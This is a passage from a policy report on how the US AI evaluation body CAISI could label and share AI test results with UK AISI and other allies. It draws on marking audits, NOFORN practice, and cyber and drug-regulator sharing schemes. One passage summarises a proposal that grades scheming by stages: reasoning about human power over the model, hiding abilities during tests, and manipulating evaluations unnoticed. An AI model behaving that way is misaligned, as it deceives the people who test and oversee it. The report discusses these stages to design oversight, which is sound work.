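Results differed widely between offices. At the Army's Combined Arms Support Command, all 44 documents lacked both the header and the block. At the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, one of 43 lacked the header and two lacked the block. Officials told the auditors that some staff had forgotten to add the markings and that others did not know drafts needed them. Software also contributed to the errors, because the Army's document registry offered a menu of old markings with no CUI option, and Navy and Air Force templates still contained the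 old "For Official Use Only" marking. An average error rate for the whole government would therefore be a poor guide to CAISI's error rate, which would depend on its own training and tools.

A later review, the DoD Inspector General's *DoD Policy and Training on Dissemination Controls for Controlled Unclassified Information* (2026), is more relevant to foreign release. Investigators gathered more than 100 documents from four evaluations of military aid to Ukraine and grouped them into 40 types. Of these, 28 had no first-page block or used the old marking. The other 12 had a dissemination restriction, and eight of those had FEDCON or FED ONLY, which exclude foreign governments. The sample is small and comes from one operation, but it suggests that some staff restrict documents by habit. The investigators partly blamed conflicting guidance on what to write when no restriction applies. They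 recommended "None" as the default, and the department agreed.

The department's own components reported that the block was missing much less often, from 9% of more than 48,000 documents in 2023 and 11% of 26,000 in 2024. The samples differ, so the gap does not prove that anyone misreported, but it is still a good reason for CAISI to have someone other than the evaluators check their labels.

Classified documents, which have older and more detailed marking rules, have similar problems. CIGIE's *Summary Report of Inspectors General Efforts* (2019), from the council of federal inspectors general, compares audits at 13 agencies. In 2013, inspectors found that staff at all 13 made errors when carrying existing classifications into new documents. In 2016, they found such errors at 11 of them. The 2013 Justice Department audit found 357 marking errors in 141 documents, according to Courthouse News.

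Such counts mix trivial errors with serious ones. The DoD Inspector General's *DoD Evaluation of Over-Classification of National Security Information* (2013) covered 1,260 classified documents and found several cases where inaccurate dissemination markings could needlessly restrict sharing. The Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Inspector General Report on Overclassification Misses the Mark* reported that 70% of the documents had some discrepancy, but objected that the evaluation mostly tested procedure. A correctly marked document can still be classified without good reason, and an evaluator could likewise format "REL TO USA, GBR" correctly on a transcript that should never leave the country.

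Decisions about individual records go wrong too. Over several years, officials withdrew documents from public access at the National Archives on national security grounds. Auditors who sampled the withdrawals found 24% clearly inappropriate and another 12% questionable, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Archive Audit Suggests Overclassification is Rampant* (2006). Those decisions concerned historical papers and the American public, so the percentages do not carry over to CAISI, but they are a reason not to assume that a decision about a particular document will be right.

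Separate decisions can also be inconsistent. The Justice Department Inspector General (2013) found officials making new classification decisions about information that was already classified, and warned that programmes could treat similar information differently. Three CAISI officials making 1,800 rulings might approve a prompt for Britain in March and refuse a nearly identical one in April. With a written class, they would at least treat both prompts alike.

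CAISI could measure error rates before choosing. For a few months, evaluators could label items as if they had authority to send them, while an official ruled on the same items without seeing the labels. A more senior reviewer could then settle the disagreements and check a random sample of the items on which the evaluators and the official agreed. If the reviewer read 150 randomly chosen items that evaluators had marked for release and found no mistakes, CAISI could be about 95% confident that the error rate for such items was below 2%. It would need a larger sample to usefully estimate how often rare but very harmful mistakes happen.

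### Why staff withhold too much

Many people complain about excessive use of NOFORN, but nobody seems to have measured it. Byman (2025), in *Improving U.S. Intelligence Sharing with Allies and Partners*, drew on more than 35 interviews with current and former American and allied officials and experts. He found that the American system often defaults to NOFORN even when a document reveals no highly sensitive sources or methods. He partly blamed the harsh penalties that individual officers face for mistakes. The interviews were anonymous, often focused on problems, and concerned intelligence rather than CUI, so they are better evidence of why NOFORN is overused than of how often.

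Staff risk little by withholding too much. An article in Lawfare describes much harsher penalties for sharing too much than for sharing too little, and none of the 13 inspectors in the CIGIE summary reported a penalty for an inappropriate classification decision. A CAISI disclosure official would have the same incentive to withhold. She might lose her job if portion C leaked, but she probably wouldn't be questioned if portion A reached London a week late. Requiring approval of every item would therefore reduce wrongful releases partly by leading officials to withhold more items that they should share.

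Restrictions also spread when nobody asks for a reason. ALSSA says that before the CUI system, staff often failed to question the labels on unclassified documents. Use of the labels grew, and allies lost access to documents as a result.

In *Beyond NOFORN*, Corbett and Danoy (2022) propose removing the NOFORN label for officials from the other Five Eyes countries who work inside American intelligence agencies. War on the Rocks' *What Allies Want* suggests replacing NOFORN with a default of release to the Five Eyes. On its *Not Releasable to Foreign Nationals (NOFORN)* page, the DoD CUI Program only asks staff to consider REL TO first.

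A new default label would not help CAISI unless an official had approved the release it records. CAISI could instead require a written reason for withholding an item as well as for sending it. If an official had not decided within three working days, the item could go to her superior. It should not be sent automatically, because the items awaiting review are the ones that could do the most damage.

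### How cyber teams and drug regulators share

Computer security teams already exchange warnings across borders using the Traffic Light Protocol, in which the sender gives each warning a label that sets how far recipients may share it. FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, maintains the protocol and issued the current version in 2022. RED limits a warning to the individuals who receive it. AMBER lets recipients share it with people who need it in their organization and its clients, and AMBER+STRICT excludes the clients. GREEN allows sharing with the wider security community, and CLEAR sets no limit. Recipients must ask the sender before sharing a warning more widely than its label allows.

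The protocol is fast partly because it applies only after the sender has decided to share. It does not replace an agency's decision to release information to a foreign government. The colours also have no legal force of their own. Their wide use is evidence that security teams find them convenient, but it is little evidence of how often recipients obey them, and no public count of breaches was found.

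CAISI could not use a colour in place of a CUI banner, but it could use DL ONLY lists to make similar distinctions between recipients.

Drug regulators face a similar problem because much of the information they exchange belongs to companies. Under 21 CFR 20.89, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may give a foreign regulator a company's confidential commercial information if the regulator shows in writing that it has the legal authority to protect the information and promises not to disclose it without permission. The FDA must also have a ground for the disclosure, such as the company's written consent or a finding that sharing would serve public health. The FDA can therefore rely on one confidentiality commitment for many exchanges, but it must still consider what it is sending.

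A 2012 law went further by allowing the FDA to share some trade secrets from inspections with foreign governments that it had certified as able to protect them. In August 2017, the FDA and the European Union made a commitment that let European regulators receive full inspection reports, including trade secrets.

CAISI has no comparable law for AI test results. It also has less leverage over its sources, because a developer can stop lending it models, whereas a drug company must give the FDA data to sell its product in the United States. But CAISI could follow the same order of decisions by checking UK AISI's legal powers and security once, getting the developer's consent in advance and reviewing only unusual material case by case. No public figures on wrongful disclosures by the FDA were found, so the FDA's experience is better evidence for the design than for any particular error rate.

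### From published proposals to a marking guide

Release by label needs a marking guide that lists each kind of information, its label and how long the label should last. American agencies already write such guides for classified information. Two proposals for sharing AI results could supply part of a guide for CAISI.

Thurnherr sorts information that the British and American institutes might share with the rest of the Network by asking whether it could contain a company's secrets, and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or harm national security. If the answer to both is no, she calls the information a "No Brainer" and says the institutes should share it by default. Her examples include evaluation standards, definitions of AI incidents and software for running tests.

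If the answer to either question is clearly yes, the information is "High Trust", and the institutes should not share it with the Network by default but might still give it to particular allies. If the answers are uncertain, the information falls into a "Gray Area" and officials decide case by case. Thurnherr puts detailed test methods in the Gray Area because they would help other institutes run evaluations but could also help an attacker draw out a model's dangerous abilities.

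A result's tier can depend on when it is shared. Thurnherr treats pre-launch test results as High Trust if the institutes share them before the model launches, and as Gray Area if they share them afterwards. Sharing them early could damage trust with the developer and help commercial or foreign rivals. She warns that the level of detail matters even after launch.

The launch date would work well in a marking guide because anyone can check it. The Gray Area category would not, because deciding case by case means approving each item. That category covers portion B and, after launch, portion A, the two portions for which CAISI would most like a standing rule. Thurnherr recognizes that her categories need finer divisions. For example, CAISI could separate ordinary test questions from methods that defeat safeguards and release only the questions by label.

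Her tiers also suit Kenya or Japan better than Britain, since she treats UK AISI as one of the two institutes doing the sharing. "High Trust" would stop CAISI from putting portion A in a Network folder before launch, but not from sending it to Britain. Byman gives a reason for treating the Network and Britain differently, quoting the scholar Jennifer Sims, who argued that the least trusted member of a group generally determines the quality of what the group exchanges.

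Pistillo and Stix sort findings by how close a model is to a dangerous ability. A "precursory capability" is their term for a simpler skill that a model must have before it can do the dangerous thing. They arrange these skills in zones that lead to a "red line", a level of risk that would be unacceptable without adequate safeguards. As a model moves through the zones, the institutes would protect the findings more strictly and warn each other.

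Pistillo and Stix illustrate their zones with scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals that conflict with those of its developers. In the early zones, the model can reason about itself and pursue goals. In later zones, it can reason about people's power over it, and then hide its abilities during tests. In the last zone, it can manipulate evaluations without anyone noticing. CAISI would have to write its own zones for cyber-offence.

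Zones would be useful for portion A because they give evaluators a fixed scale in place of words like "moderate". However, the findings that need the strictest protection are also the ones an ally most urgently needs. A stricter zone should therefore have a faster review and a shorter list of readers.

Zones are much less informative about the other portions. A model in a low zone might find a serious flaw in a hospital's software, and its developer's design details would still be trade secrets. Pistillo and Stix also imagine a "REL TO AISI" label that would give cleared staff at all the institutes access in principle. CAISI could not use it for CUI, because a REL TO marking must name approved countries or organizations, and "AISI" would leave evaluators to guess which institutes qualified.

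Neither proposal is ready to serve as a marking guide, but CAISI could combine them. An entry might begin with the kind of information, then cover how dangerous the ability is, whether the model is on sale and who wants the result. For example, evaluators might send UK AISI any score in the lower cyber zones on the day they produce it, while an official reads scores in the top zone within one working day.

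The guide would need regular checks. The CIGIE summary reports that inspectors sampled 472 classification guides at five agencies. At four of the five, most guides lacked required elements, such as a contact for challenging a classification. CAISI should name that contact in its guide, give each entry a review date and suspend an entry as soon as someone finds a serious mistake in it.

### Labels that software enforces

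Software can enforce a label once a person has chosen it. The label is stored in the file as data, and the contents are encrypted. When a British tester opens the file, a server checks her identity, employer and project before it supplies the key. The server can also record each reader, end access on a set date and withdraw it early if a tester changes jobs. A mail system can block a NOFORN page from being sent to a foreign address.

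Such tools would prevent some ordinary slips, like saving a document with no marking. In an audit, the DoD Inspector General recommended a department-wide tool that would fill in markings from a set of criteria. The department agreed with the idea in 2023 but did not commit to a plan. As of January 2026, seven of the audit's eight recommendations to the responsible Under Secretary were still open.

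Badly maintained tools can cause errors too. Inspectors in the CIGIE summary blamed inaccurate and outdated marking software for some of the mistakes they found. One Air Force unit lost its email marking tool when the department moved to new office software. CAISI would have to update its tool whenever it changed the marking guide, and test the tool on old documents before using it on new ones.

The server can check that a reader works for UK AISI, but it cannot control what she does with the file or stop her from photographing the screen. It also cannot check whether an evaluator chose the right label, so it will deliver a wrongly marked transcript like any other. Portion B is especially vulnerable because British testers must decrypt the tasks to run them. After that, the security of the tasks depends on the computers that run the test.

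Software may be more useful for choosing which transcripts an official should read. In many cyber tests, the testers know which weakness they planted and which machines the model may attack. A program could hold for review any transcript in which the model reached another machine or got in by an unexpected route. That would probably have caught the flaw in portion C, even though nobody foresaw it. The program could still miss a transcript in which the model found a flaw but did not use it, so the official should also read a random sample of the transcripts it passed.

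### A route for each portion

A mixed system suits the invented report best. CAISI could begin with results for models whose weights anyone can download, since these raise fewer obstacles, and extend the system to unreleased models once it has measured its own errors. The table gives the routes for sharing the report as it stands with UK AISI, assuming that UK AISI has accepted written confidentiality terms and the developer has agreed in advance to share scores and settings. For other Network members, an official should first decide which portions each may receive, and no member should get results on the basis of a label alone before the model's launch.

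| Portion | Route to UK AISI | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A: score and threshold judgement | Standing authorization, with a covering letter in place of a CUI label; one-day review for the top cyber zone or any mention of a classified finding | A warning loses much of its value at launch, and a short, standard statement is easy to define in advance |
| B: test tasks and prompting methods | Release by label for tasks that an official cleared before the test; review for methods that defeat safeguards, other agencies' tasks and anything export rules may cover | An official can read the tasks in advance, but a leaked method may work on many models |
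| C: transcripts with an unpatched flaw | Review of each transcript that software or an evaluator flags; release by label for the rest, with random checks | Nobody can define an unforeseen flaw in advance, and a leak could do serious harm before customers install the repair |
| D: details of the unreleased model | Version and settings travel with A; the developer approves or sends anything else | The secrets belong to the developer, and a label gives CAISI no authority to disclose them |
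| E: answers about nuclear weapons | No release by label; an Energy Department reviewer reads the answers, and CAISI sends only a short judgement that the department's guidance treats as unclassified | Accurate answers may be Restricted Data, which needs its own legal route abroad |
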